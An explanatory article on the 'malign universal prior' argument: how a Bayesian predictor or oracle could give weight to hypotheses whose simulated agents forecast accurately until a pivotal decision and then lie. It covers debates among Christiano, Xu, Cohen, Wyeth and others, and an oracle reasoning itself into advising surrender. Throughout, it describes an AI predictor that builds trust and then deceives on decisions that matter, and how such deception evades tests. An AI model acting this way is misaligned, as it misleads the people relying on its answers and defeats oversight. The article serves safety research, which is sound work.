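# How manipulative hypotheses gain influence through predictions that guide decisions or refer to themselves

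## What is a manipulative hypothesis, and how could an honest predictor contain one?

A manipulative hypothesis is a candidate explanation inside a prediction system that generally forecasts well but shapes some of its answers to influence whoever uses them. Most of the literature calls it a malign hypothesis. The idea belongs to the theory of Bayesian prediction, in which a system weighs many explanations of its data and uses all of them in each forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that an ideal predictor of this kind would give substantial weight to such hypotheses, even though nobody had put them there and the predictor had no aims of its own.

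The argument matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI systems that only answer questions, because they think these would be safer than systems that act on their own. If a manipulative hypothesis can gain weight inside such a system even when its answers are accurate, the danger should lie mainly in predictions that people act on and predictions that help bring about their own outcome.

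### Prediction as a weighted mixture

A Bayesian predictor that forecasts rain starts with a large stock of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation. Each hypothesis has a weight before any data arrive, and these weights make up the prior. A common way to set them is by description length, the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis in some fixed language. Every extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

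The weights then change as observations come in. Log loss is the penalty, in bits, for the probability that a hypothesis gave to what then happened: if that probability was p, the loss is −log₂ p. A probability of one half costs one bit, a quarter costs two, and certainty in the right outcome costs nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by p, so description length and forecasting error end up in the same currency:

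posterior weight ∝ 2^−(description length + total log loss)

The posterior is the resulting set of weights, scaled so that they add up to one.

Suppose hypothesis A takes 20 bits to describe and gives rain a probability of one quarter every day, while hypothesis B takes 25 bits and gives rain one half. At the start, A has 32 times the weight of B. Then it rains for ten days, which adds 20 bits to A's total and 10 to B's. The totals are now 40 and 35, so B has 32 times the weight of A. To forecast tomorrow, the predictor averages the two hypotheses by weight (32/33 × 0.5 + 1/33 × 0.25) and gives rain a probability of about 49%.

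*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents this averaging as a safety advantage. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still shows a risk, whereas a system that had settled on one explanation might show none. But averaging also lets a bad hypothesis distort the prediction. Suppose two hypotheses have agreed on everything so far and each has half the weight. An engineer who repairs dam gates only when their risk of failure is above 20% asks how likely one is to fail this winter. One hypothesis gives 30% and the other falsely gives zero, so the predictor reports 15% and the engineer doesn't repair the gate. A hypothesis with weight w can shift the reported probability by at most w, which is why much of the debate concerns how much weight a manipulative hypothesis could have.

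### The universal prior

Christiano's argument concerns an idealised predictor whose theory the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its hypotheses are all computer programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates. The predictor weights the hypotheses by simplicity, then updates the weights using Bayes' rule.

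*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) defines the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, by giving a weight to every program that prints a string when it runs without input. The weight halves with every additional bit of the program's length. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011 and scales them to add up to one. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and it depends on the programming language used to measure length.

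The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run. A short program that runs for a billion billion years therefore counts as simpler than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. This notion of simplicity is odd to a programmer, and it allows some very strange hypotheses.

### How agents get into the mixture

Xu asks what sort of program would best predict the next thing that a particular person types. One candidate simulates the person and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and another simulates the whole universe from its beginning, then picks out the typing. The programs for the larger simulations may well be shorter, because the early universe is easier to specify than a room with a person in it, though the instruction for finding one keyboard in the universe will be long. A further candidate simulates a different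 universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and output what the person types.

That last program is indirect, but an indirect program is sometimes the shortest way to produce an output. Xu illustrates this with an invented language that works like the programming language Python, except that the programmer has to type every character of code ten times. Almost any long program becomes shorter if it opens with the one command that runs ordinary Python and then continues in ordinary Python. Nearly all the shortest programs would therefore bypass any safety features the invented language had. Xu worries that another universe could serve as a shortcut in the same way.

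The argument then goes through four steps.

1. *A short program describes a universe.* Simple rules can produce rich behaviour. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Depending on the language, programmers have written it in between 6 and 96 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and about 2 for a rule that says which cell to read and how often, and arrives at perhaps 16 bytes in all, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The length of the rules is well established. That an eight-by-eight starting pattern is enough to produce intelligent life is a guess, and Xu offers it as one.

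2. *Agents arise there.* Evolution is itself a simple regularity, so Xu expects it to appear in many lawful universes and to produce beings with preferences. In a hospitable universe those beings would spread, and after a long enough time they would control much of what happens in it.

3. *The agents learn that predictors exist elsewhere.* They study their own physics and find that a short program would generate it. They also work out that other civilisations might predict with something like the universal prior, in which case a program that contains them is among the hypotheses. Some of these civilisations would use their predictions to make important decisions. One of Xu's examples, which he calls contrived, is the question of which program to write and run next. Agents who could influence the answer might get a program written that served their values, or even one that contained them.

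4. *The agents control the output.* A program that simulates a universe still has to print something, so it must include a rule for reading bits out of the simulation. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. By moving iron, people could decide what that program prints. This particular rule is long-winded and would carry little weight. The agents would look for the simplest rules by which anyone might read bits from their universe, and arrange the few regions that those rules pick out. There they could write accurate predictions of someone else's data for as long as that served them, and a slanted prediction when a decision depended on it.

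The ideal predictor's forecast depends on what each program prints, and what this program prints depends on what the agents in it do. The agents can therefore influence the forecast without any signal passing between universes, and whether they exist anywhere else makes no difference to the calculation. A real system could not run a simulated universe to the end, but it might reason about such an explanation in outline, as an astronomer reasons about a star without tracking its atoms, and give it some credence on that basis.

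Xu argues that a program can predict honestly for a while and then turn manipulative without containing an instruction to switch. The program contains only the rules of a universe, a starting state and a rule for reading bits. Agents in that universe work out for themselves the plan to predict well and then exploit the resulting influence, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This answers the simplest objection, which is that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts honestly and should therefore lose to it. The argument also needs this indirect description of our world to be shorter than an ordinary one, or at least close to it, and Xu's answer does not establish that. Xu describes the argument as nearer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes, since a single simple universe with interested inhabitants might be enough. In *Changing my mind about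 Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take the idea more seriously but still had many reservations.

### An honest report of a bad hypothesis

Throughout this story, the predictor works as designed, weighing hypotheses by a fixed rule and reporting the weighted average. The agents described by one of its hypotheses have a goal, but the predictor itself has no preference about which program anyone runs next or whether the dam gate holds.

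Banning hypotheses that describe agents would not solve the problem, because a predictor with no model of the intentions of central bankers, burglars and poker players would forecast badly. In an ordinary hypothesis about a burglar, the burglar's aims help explain where the jewellery went. A manipulative hypothesis differs in that the agents it describes control the forecast itself.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define "honest" narrowly, as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The prior, the class of models and the data determine the output, and no preference about the effects of an answer influences it. They say explicitly that an honest predictor can be mistaken, for instance because its prior is bad or it has too little data. A predictor could fully meet this definition and still pass on a false answer from a manipulative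 hypothesis, because that answer contributes to the average the predictor reports.

### Oracles and the Scientist AI

An oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others studied the idea in the 2010s as a way to benefit from a very capable system without letting it act in the world. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, an oracle can still affect the world because its answers inform people who act.

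The most developed current proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors described in the 2025 paper. Its world model generates theories that explain the data as causes and effects, and gives more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Its inference machine, a neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. The system carries no memory from one query to the next. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on statements that separate direct observations from claims, so that "someone wrote X" does not count as the same kind of evidence as X. They also surround the predictor with a scaffold, ordinary code that decides which answers to release. Much of this is still a plan, and the 2026 paper specifies what separating observations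 from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. But the network is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. If the posterior contains a manipulative hypothesis, a better approximation will reproduce it more exactly. Bengio and colleagues respond directly to Christiano's concern, arguing that a preference for short theories should work against hidden agendas, but they say the threat needs more research.

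A similar worry with a different cause is that training might produce a neural network that pursues a goal of its own, which researchers call an inner optimiser. A neural network only approximates the posterior, and an inner optimiser's false answers would depart from it. A perfect Bayesian calculation would therefore not contain those answers, but it would still contain a manipulative hypothesis.

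The other worry is that developers who keep whichever version of a predictor scores best after release will favour versions whose answers make the world easier to predict, even if nobody intends that. Bengio and colleagues respond by training on a fixed set of data and forbidding any signal from the effects of the predictor's answers. This removes the reward for steering events, but it does not remove a manipulative hypothesis that gained its weight by fitting the fixed data. The paper's safety theorem also does not settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

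### Two openings

A manipulative hypothesis gains nothing from a false answer that nobody uses, and it stands to lose weight once the truth is known. Its first opportunity is the decision-relevant query, a question whose answer changes what someone does. For example, a couple ask on Thursday whether it will rain on Saturday so they can choose between a garden and a hall for their wedding. The answer affects where they hold the wedding but not the weather. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from a more consequential case, in which people ask a predictor what a person would produce after a year of thought in a sealed room, and let the prediction guide their actions.

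The other opportunity is the self-referential query, a question whose true answer depends on the predictor's answer. Bengio and colleagues mention election forecasts that influence the vote. A more everyday case is a town that asks whether its petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. If the published forecast is 95%, drivers queue to fill their tanks and the stations run dry, but if it is 5%, drivers stay at home and the stations don't run out. Either forecast can look accurate by Monday, so a hypothesis could choose between them and lose very little weight.

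## Why would such a hypothesis save its false answers for predictions that people act on?

A false answer lowers a hypothesis's weight, and it brings influence only if somebody acts on it. The agents that a manipulative hypothesis describes would therefore do best to forecast accurately almost everywhere, and to give false answers only where influencing a decision matters more to them than the lost weight.

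Suppose a small country's army uses a predictor for weather forecasts. Nearly all its questions are routine, such as whether fog will delay Tuesday's supply lorries. One winter, though, the general asks whether the border river will freeze hard enough this month to carry an invading army. She will send troops to the river only if the reported probability is above 50%, so the query is decision-relevant. Nothing she does will affect the ice, so the query isn't self-referential and a false answer can't make itself true. The agents in one of the predictor's hypotheses would like the invasion to succeed.

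### The price of a lie

Suppose the true probability of a hard freeze is 0.9. An honest hypothesis gives that figure and the manipulative one gives 0.1. If the river freezes, the honest hypothesis loses 0.15 bits and the manipulative one loses 3.32. The difference is log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, which means that the manipulative hypothesis now has a ninth of its former weight relative to the honest one. If the river stays open, as it will one time in ten, the difference is just as large in the other direction and the lie looks like foresight. On average the lie costs

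0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9 = 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.54 bits

A hypothesis might well survive one such false answer, but a hundred would typically reduce its relative weight by about 254 bits. In a typical hundred, the false answer does badly ninety times, each time dividing the weight by nine, and does well ten times, each time multiplying it by nine. The net effect is to divide the weight by nine eighty times, which is the same as dividing it by a 77-digit number. A hypothesis that regularly gave false answers to routine questions would therefore have almost no influence left when it came to a prediction that people act on.

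The manipulative hypothesis loses much less by telling smaller lies. If it gives 0.8 instead of 0.9, it loses only about 0.05 bits on average, so it could slant nearly fifty answers this way for the same loss as a single answer of 0.1. A slant of that size might be enough to change a decision that is already close. An answer of 0.001 would lose it about 8.5 bits, yet would lower the predictor's average only slightly more than an answer of 0.1.

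The agents gain nothing from a false forecast of fog if the lorries leave at the same time anyway, but a false forecast about the river might decide a war. The weight they lose for it may not matter afterwards, because they already have what they wanted and the country may no longer have an army to use their forecasts.

Similarly, a wartime double agent sends months of true reports about minor troop movements, which do his own side little harm, so that the enemy will believe one false report about where the invasion will land.

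For this reason, a good record is weak evidence against manipulation. As long as the manipulative hypothesis gives the same answers as the honest one, both have the same log loss, and Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same amount. Ten years of excellent fog forecasts will get rid of hypotheses that forecast fog badly, and any whose false answers show up in the record, but they won't change the ratio between these two.

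A hypothesis isn't penalized for a false answer if nobody ever learns the true one. A commenter on Xu's post argues that manipulative agents could give false answers only on important decisions that bring no feedback. The commenter thinks the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and still had time to recover from a catastrophe.

### How much weight the lie needs

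Because the predictor reports an average, a lie needs weight behind it. If the manipulative hypothesis has posterior weight w and all the others give a freeze a probability of 0.9, the general receives

(1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8w

The last column of the table assumes that only two hypotheses remain and that they have predicted everything equally well so far. Their weights then differ only because their description lengths do.

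| Weight of the manipulative hypothesis | Probability of a freeze that the general receives | Its length compared with the honest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 10 bits longer |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 3.2 bits longer |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | equal |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 3.2 bits shorter |

If the hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, its lie doesn't change the general's decision. She still receives a probability of 0.899 and sends her troops, and the hypothesis loses 2.5 bits on average. To keep the troops away, it must already have at least half the weight when she asks.

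A manipulative hypothesis can't earn that weight just by predicting accurately, because an equally accurate honest hypothesis gains just as much. Accuracy lets it outlast less accurate hypotheses, but to overtake an equally accurate one it has to be shorter. This is demanding because ten extra bits, little more than one typed character, are enough to reduce a hypothesis's share of the weight from half to a thousandth.

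### Why important data might be cheap to describe

An honest hypothesis about the army's weather data needs long directions to one thermometer on one hillside, like the program that had to find one keyboard in a simulated universe. A manipulative hypothesis needs a rule for reading bits out of its own universe. If the two sets of laws are about equally long, the shorter hypothesis is the one that can pick out the army's data with shorter instructions.

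The argument is that the manipulative hypothesis has a shortcut, because the agents it describes care only about the few data streams that feed important decisions, and they can learn where those streams are by simulating many other worlds.

As an invented example, suppose there are 2⁶⁰ streams of data that someone might record, and about a million of them (2²⁰) guide important decisions. An honest hypothesis that identifies the army's stream by its place in the full list needs 60 bits. The agents only have to cover the million important streams. They find the many places from which someone might read their universe, and imitate a different important stream in each. About one in 2²⁰ of the programs that read from those places will then match the army's data, so specifying a match takes 20 bits, 40 fewer than the honest hypothesis needs. If the rule for reading from the agents' universe adds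 40 bits, the two hypotheses have equal weight. If it adds only 30, the manipulative hypothesis has about a thousand times as much weight as the honest one.

The program doesn't need to define an important decision, because the agents work out which decisions are important and when to lie. Critics object that an honest program could take a similar shortcut, and that the agents may not be able to tell where anyone is reading from.

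The length of a program depends on the language, so agents would concentrate on predictors that use a language in which their own universe is short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, though he says he isn't sure. By ignoring the others, the agents could devote a million to a billion times as much of their predictive power to the universes they care about, an advantage of roughly 20 to 30 bits. Researchers sometimes call this advantage the anthropic update, because it comes from taking account of who is making the prediction and how.

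Xu then supposes that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to attract the agents' attention, which adds another 10 bits. Thirty bits would be enough to raise a hypothesis from a billionth of the weight to about half, so the effect would be very large if these guesses are anywhere near right.

The agents can't predict better than the universal prior everywhere, because a theorem rules out any method that beats it across all possible distributions of data. Xu answers that they don't want to. They can accept terrible predictions for universes without life, or without anyone who uses such a predictor, in return for better ones elsewhere. The fog forecasts still have to be good, because they belong to the same stream as the question about the river.

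Xu also compares the size of these descriptions with the amount of data a predictor would have seen, which he puts at a million bytes or more by the time people use it for an important decision. That data would show that people have built such a predictor, which language it uses and that a lot depends on the answer. Describing his universe with agents in it would take at most about a thousand bytes, leaving plenty of room to specify agents who care about this particular decision. But an honest hypothesis has the same million bytes in which to specify the thermometer. The comparison therefore shows that a manipulative hypothesis could fit, but not that it would outweigh an honest one, and Xu suspects that he may have the argument backwards.

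If much of the advantage comes from knowing which language the predictor uses, people might remove it by making the language hard to guess. Xu suggests choosing the language based on very precise historical data, so that agents elsewhere would have to simulate our history in great detail to identify it. No group of agents would then have a special reason to concentrate on us. This works only if such simulations require a lot of computation for everyone and different groups can't coordinate their efforts. Xu is not sure that either condition holds.

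### The oracle that recommends surrender

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi reaches much the same conclusion without starting from short programs. He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always gives its best prediction of what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people have to choose between war and giving in. For each option, they ask the oracle how likely it is that humanity's president will approve of how they handled the crisis ten years later.

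On any normal calculation the oracle should favour war, because humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations would take little compute, and a civilisation that wanted to could run millions of these simulations for every real decision of this kind. The oracle can't tell whether it is in one of them, so it concludes that it probably is.

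The oracle then considers why anyone would run such a simulation. One natural reason is to influence real oracles. With enough simulated oracles, a real one will think that it is probably simulated too, and it will predict whatever the simulators would arrange. To work out what they would want, the oracle estimates what kinds of civilisation tend to arise across many universes. It finds that human values are rather odd and the aliens' values more common, so the simulators are more likely to side with the aliens.

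Simulators who want the humans to surrender would show a disapproving president to any simulated oracle that advised war, and an approving one to any that advised surrender. The oracle calculates that it is probably in one of these simulations, so it reports that surrender is more likely to win approval. If it is the real oracle, the humans give up their territory, and the simulators cannot make the real president approve.

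The oracle doesn't need to be nearly certain that it is simulated. Suppose that a real president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.2, and that the simulators would always reward surrender and punish war. If s is the probability of being in a simulation, the oracle gives

approval after war = 0.9 × (1 − s)

approval after surrender = 0.2 × (1 − s) + s

Surrender is the better choice when s, the probability that the oracle is simulated, is above about 41%. If there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, and the oracle is equally likely to be any of them, s is about 99.9999%.

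Here s plays the same role as the weight w in the general's forecast, and the simulators also follow the policy that makes best use of it. Until the moment of decision, a simulated oracle sees exactly what a real one sees, so the oracle can't conclude that it is real because nothing supernatural has happened yet. The simulators have no reason to intervene until it has answered.

The oracle's guess about the aliens' values is the weakest part of the story. But Matolcsi points out that all the possible simulators would share at least one interest. They would like humanity to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators tend to value and then serves those values. They would have much less reason to favor different answers to a question about whether to do that.

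### Whether people should share the oracle's belief

One might reply that the oracle hasn't been fooled, and in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes having once thought something similar. If an ideal predictor takes seriously that it may be in a simulation, and expects the simulators to interfere, perhaps people should take this seriously too, and there is no attack to worry about.

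Matolcsi accepts part of this. If people had the same evidence as the oracle that they were in a simulation, they might sensibly try to please whoever was running it. But their evidence may be different. In his story, the aliens take over a border planet, and a poor farmer asks why simulators who cared only about the oracle would have simulated his life in such detail. This is an excellent argument given the farmer's evidence, but it doesn't persuade the oracle, which believes that the simulators produced only the one sentence it just heard from him and not the rest of his life.

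Matolcsi thinks the more damaging mistake was asking the oracle for a probability at all. Even if the designers made the oracle assume that the humans around it were as real as itself, someone could still simulate all of humanity on Earth. This would take few resources compared with what the simulator could gain, since the decisions people make before they spread to other stars could affect a whole universe. The oracle would again conclude that it was probably in a simulation, this time with everyone else.

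But the decision matters far more if it is real. In the real world it settles who controls large parts of the universe, while in a simulation it affects only the small area the simulators have set aside. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, and the real decision matters a trillion times as much as a simulated one. A probability counts each case equally, so the simulations together have a million times as much influence on the answer as the real case. If each case is instead weighted by its stakes, the real case has a million times as much influence as all the simulations together. The people in the story asked for a probability, but they wanted advice that took the stakes into account.

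Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will see some sign of it, but he wouldn't bet a friend $100 on that, because the money would be worthless to him if he won. His solution requires people to say how much is at stake in each possible case. A system that only reports probabilities doesn't do that for them, however accurate it is.

### What the argument needs from the universal prior

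The universal prior appears late in Matolcsi's account, as the answer to a technical problem. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, with no way to say which are more numerous. One solution is to give each moment more weight the more briefly one can describe its universe and its place in that universe. As Matolcsi understands it, the universal prior does this.

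Matolcsi sees only one difference between his argument and the original, which is where the simulators get their influence. In his version, they live in a large universe and outweigh reality by running very many simulations. In the original, they might run just one, from a very easily described place in a very easily described universe. He therefore thinks his argument doesn't depend on several famous puzzles, including whether life could arise in a universe with extremely short rules and how anyone could use a prior that no computer can calculate. Even if those puzzles defeated the original version, simulators in universes like ours could still run more simulations, and the oracle would only need to make reasonable guesses about them.

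Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar point in a review of Xu's post. In her example, you wake in a chalk circle with no memories, surrounded by seven wizards who have summoned you to save their world. You are extremely intelligent and soon understand how magic works there, but you can't explain why you are the Holy One and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Then you realise that many civilisations would have a reason to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. This idea explains why you have that point of view, although it explains the laws of magic no better than the ordinary account does, and you begin to serve the simulators.

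This is the same saving as in the example of the army's data, since an important point of view is easier to pick out than an ordinary one. Kosoy thinks the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations. She calls a system with this last feature "cartesian". It must explain both how the world works and why it sees what it sees. Kosoy expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful AI of this kind, even if it doesn't use anything like the universal prior.

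Matolcsi is much less worried, and doubts that the scenario will matter in practice for some time. He sees more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and why acting on its predictions is dangerous. The scenario also assumes that the oracle is remarkably good at guessing what strangers in other universes want. His version of the argument no longer depends on one mathematical ideal, but it still needs a predictor that reasons this way and trusts its conclusions.

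### Idle questions and pivotal ones

If the argument is right, a predictor's safety depends on what it is asked. The army's predictor might be perfectly reliable about fog for ten years and dangerous on the day the general asks about the river, even if nothing in it has changed. More tests with fog wouldn't help, because both hypotheses would pass them. A useful test would need a question on which the agents wanted to lie, and they would have every reason to work out whether it was a real decision or a test.

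The most dangerous questions would be those whose answers decide the most. Xu mentions a desperate measure, suggested by Christiano, in which people use the universal prior to construct the goals of a system that will control the entire future. It is hard to think of a decision that more agents would want to influence, and Xu expects the resulting goals would probably represent some simulated universe.

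Unimportant questions may not be completely safe either. Xu speculates that some agents might value good predictions for their own sake and predict well enough on these questions to gain weight. They would have no reason to lie in their answers, but they might want our world to become more predictable. Xu calls this part of his discussion highly experimental. The argument is much weaker than the one about important decisions because it depends on agents having an unusual preference.

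Because a manipulative hypothesis loses weight when it lies, one precaution is to divide a large decision into smaller ones and learn the result of each before making the next. Suppose the general asks every week whether the river will freeze that week, and moves her troops accordingly. The true probability is always 0.9, and the river does freeze each time. A manipulative hypothesis that starts with nine-tenths of the weight keeps the troops away in the first week and falls to one half. In the second week the general receives a prediction of exactly 50%, so the troops stay away again, and the hypothesis falls to one tenth. In the third week she receives 82% and sends them. This protects her only if the country can survive two undefended weeks, and it may not be possible to divide a choice between war and surrender into weekly decisions.

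## Can a hypothesis really find and win the predictions that matter?

The general's predictor would mislead her only if the manipulative hypothesis had at least as much weight as the honest one when she asked about the river. Whether it could have that much weight depends on how many bits it takes to describe agents who find the army's data, imitate it and then choose to lie. Researchers have argued about this since 2016, mostly in blog posts and their comments.

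### Directions to the data

Both hypotheses must include directions for finding their data. One set leads to the thermometer on the hillside, and the other to the place where agents are imitating it. These directions may well be longer than the laws of physics. Around 2018, a writer using the name X4vier asked Christiano why the agents would have any advantage if both sets of directions are awkward.

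Christiano agreed that both hypotheses need bits to give directions to their data, but thought the agents' hypothesis would need fewer. The agents can write in whichever place is easiest to read from, whereas the soldier who put up the thermometer wasn't trying to make it easy to find from outside the universe. An honest program could compete only if it also searched specifically for important data, and Christiano thought it would have to describe that search in very few bits.

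In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the universe where someone uses the predictor Predictoria, and the one whose inhabitants want to influence it Adversaria. Adversaria runs many simulations of Predictoria and alters them just after important decisions. Wyeth quotes a simple version from another researcher, Wei Dai, in which both universes have the same laws of physics. The two descriptions are then

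real Predictoria = laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + directions to the planet

simulated Predictoria = laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + directions to the simulation

The laws add the same length to both hypotheses, and Adversaria's technology adds none, because it develops from the starting conditions. Any difference in length must come from the starting conditions and the directions, and neither hypothesis is obviously longer.

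Wyeth used to reject the argument because Adversaria also has to specify which planet it is simulating. He changed his mind because Adversaria would only simulate places where someone makes decisions. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that a predictor runs on a computer, so it allows for data from inside a star or a dust cloud. An honest hypothesis needs extra bits to rule these out, while Adversaria gets most of that information without them. Its agents gain this advantage from what Wyeth thinks is a mistake in the universal prior, which doesn't account for the fact that anything making predictions about our universe is also part of it.

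Wyeth still isn't sure that the saving would make up for having to specify Adversaria's physics. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly quickly, because specifying a very late moment would take a long description. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power, and they have to care a great deal about other universes, which he suspects may be a philosophical mistake. Predictoria's predictor also has to be able to reason about them.

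Adversaria also loses weight as time passes. A complete hypothesis has to specify when the simulators will intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,024 moments can be described in under ten bits. Each time one of these moments passes without interference, the hypothesis loses some credibility. Wyeth concludes that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene, but this could take many years, and the fear would be strongest around important decisions. Overall, he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

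### A tape the agents cannot see

Five years after Christiano's post, the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that the agents would have no way to work out how to produce the false predictions they wanted. He pictured each hypothesis as a simple computer that does its calculations on one set of tapes, where the agents' universe exists, and prints its predictions on another. The computer never reads the output tape, so the agents can't see what is on it. For every computer that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely one that prints a 0 instead. So agents who want the next digit to be 1 can't tell whether to move iron to the Moon or take it away.

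Cohen gives the example of a computer with ten internal states, an input tape and two working tapes. It has 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the agents can't reduce this uncertainty by studying their own physics.

He also doubted that they would want to lie. If they think their simulated universe keeps running because its output has matched real data so far, they should expect a false answer to end the simulation. If one eccentric in a thousand wanted to lie anyway, the other 999 would have good reason to stop them.

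Christiano answers the problem of ones and zeros by having the agents print a whole record of someone else's data before the lie. Suppose the record so far is 0110 and they want the next digit to be 1, so they print 01101. A computer that swaps the digits would print 10010. Its first four digits don't match the record, so the hypothesis that uses it has already lost its weight and the fifth digit doesn't matter. The only computers left are those that read the agents' code correctly, and they all print a 1.

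The agents can also write in many places at once. Christiano imagines a civilisation that writes its message in high-energy physics experiments, in star-sized clumps of matter and on vast numbers of cameras. This takes a tiny share of its resources, and the civilisation never finds out whether any of it worked.

Nearly all these attempts would fail, but nearly all rules for reading data would also miss the general's thermometer. Christiano supposes, for example, that one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads a particular camera on Earth and one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the highest-energy events in the universe. The agents would then have a 400-bit advantage. Christiano invented these figures, and the argument depends heavily on them.

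Christiano also thinks the agents' reluctance would make little difference. If a civilisation has only a 1% chance of making the attempt, that adds about seven bits to the description. Cohen replied that sensible agents don't make decisions at random. If the explanation needs a few extra bits for odd behaviour at every step, he argued, the agents' intelligence contributes very little to it. Christiano answered that agents with a large lead could act less often and lose little control. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their chance of acting lowers this only to 99.8%.

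### Sixty-six bits, or perhaps ten the other way

Cohen then estimated how many bits each part of the story would need. He gave wide ranges to show where his estimates might end up after an hour of thought.

| What the description has to include | Cohen's estimate (bits) | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The computer prints nothing before they do | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
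| They decide to imitate data that guides important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the manipulative hypothesis** | **96** | |
| An honest program that looks for important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

Both hypotheses would still have to pick out the army's data from all the other important data, which adds the same number of bits to each. On these estimates, the honest hypothesis is 66 bits shorter, and the general would never notice the lie.

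Christiano had expected an honest program of this kind to be long, because it has to describe the universal prior in the prior's own language, which is usually harder than describing a simple universe. Cohen thought the agents would face the same difficulty. Christiano also noticed that the fourth and fifth estimates add up to 20 bits, which means only about one civilisation in a million would try. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

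His main reply was that a manipulative program could search too. If an honest program can look through many universes for important data, a manipulative one can look through them for a signal that agents have deliberately made easy to find. This search would replace the first three lines of the table. Cohen agreed that it would save a lot of bits and lowered his third estimate from 40 bits to 25. His first guess was that the two searches differed in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

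The 66-bit gap had nearly disappeared. Christiano thought the new search would also make most of the fourth line unnecessary, since the agents who build such signals are the ones who want to influence predictors. That leaves five bits for the decision to lie. If the search for signals is 15 bits shorter than the search for important data, the manipulative hypothesis is ten bits ahead and has 99.9% of the weight, but if the search for signals is 15 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth. Neither of them had a way to measure this difference.

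### Rivals who want opposite answers

If one group of agents can influence predictors, many others probably can too, and they will want different things. Some would like the general to think the river will freeze, and others that it won't. X4vier suspected each group would get so little influence for so much work that it might prefer to use its computers for something else, such as simulating happy copies of itself.

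Christiano replied that how much influence a group can gain depends on how many groups are trying. If hardly any are, the predictor is mostly honest and a small effort gains a lot of influence, so more groups join in. Groups stop joining when the influence is no longer worth the effort, and Christiano argued that manipulators would have most of the weight by then. X4vier accepted this.

Opposite lies also don't cancel out in a way that helps the general. Suppose that half the manipulators give a freeze a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, while the honest hypothesis gives 0.9. If the manipulators have a tenth of the weight between them, she receives

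0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

and sends her troops. If they have 99.9% of the weight, she receives about 0.50, and she would receive almost the same figure if the true probability were 0.2. No single group has got its way, but the forecast no longer tells her anything about the ice.

Christiano expects the groups to do better than this by compromising and sharing the influence, though he calls this a minority view. Wyeth is more doubtful. None of these civilisations can calculate the prior they are trying to influence, so they may find it hard to reason about each other.

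A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post from about 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, asks why the agents in that argument would agree to manipulate anyone. The agents would also want to know which universe they are in, and by spending resources to deceive predictors, they help create a world in which beings like themselves get deceived. The argument works better if the agents are safe from the same trick, but it doesn't explain why they would be.

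### The computing bill

The agents in this story do an enormous amount of work. They have to search through simulated universes for predictors, then reproduce ten years of readings from one thermometer before they can lie about the river. The universal prior doesn't penalize this work because it depends only on a program's length. A real predictor has limited time to compute, though, because it has to give the general her answer before the invasion.

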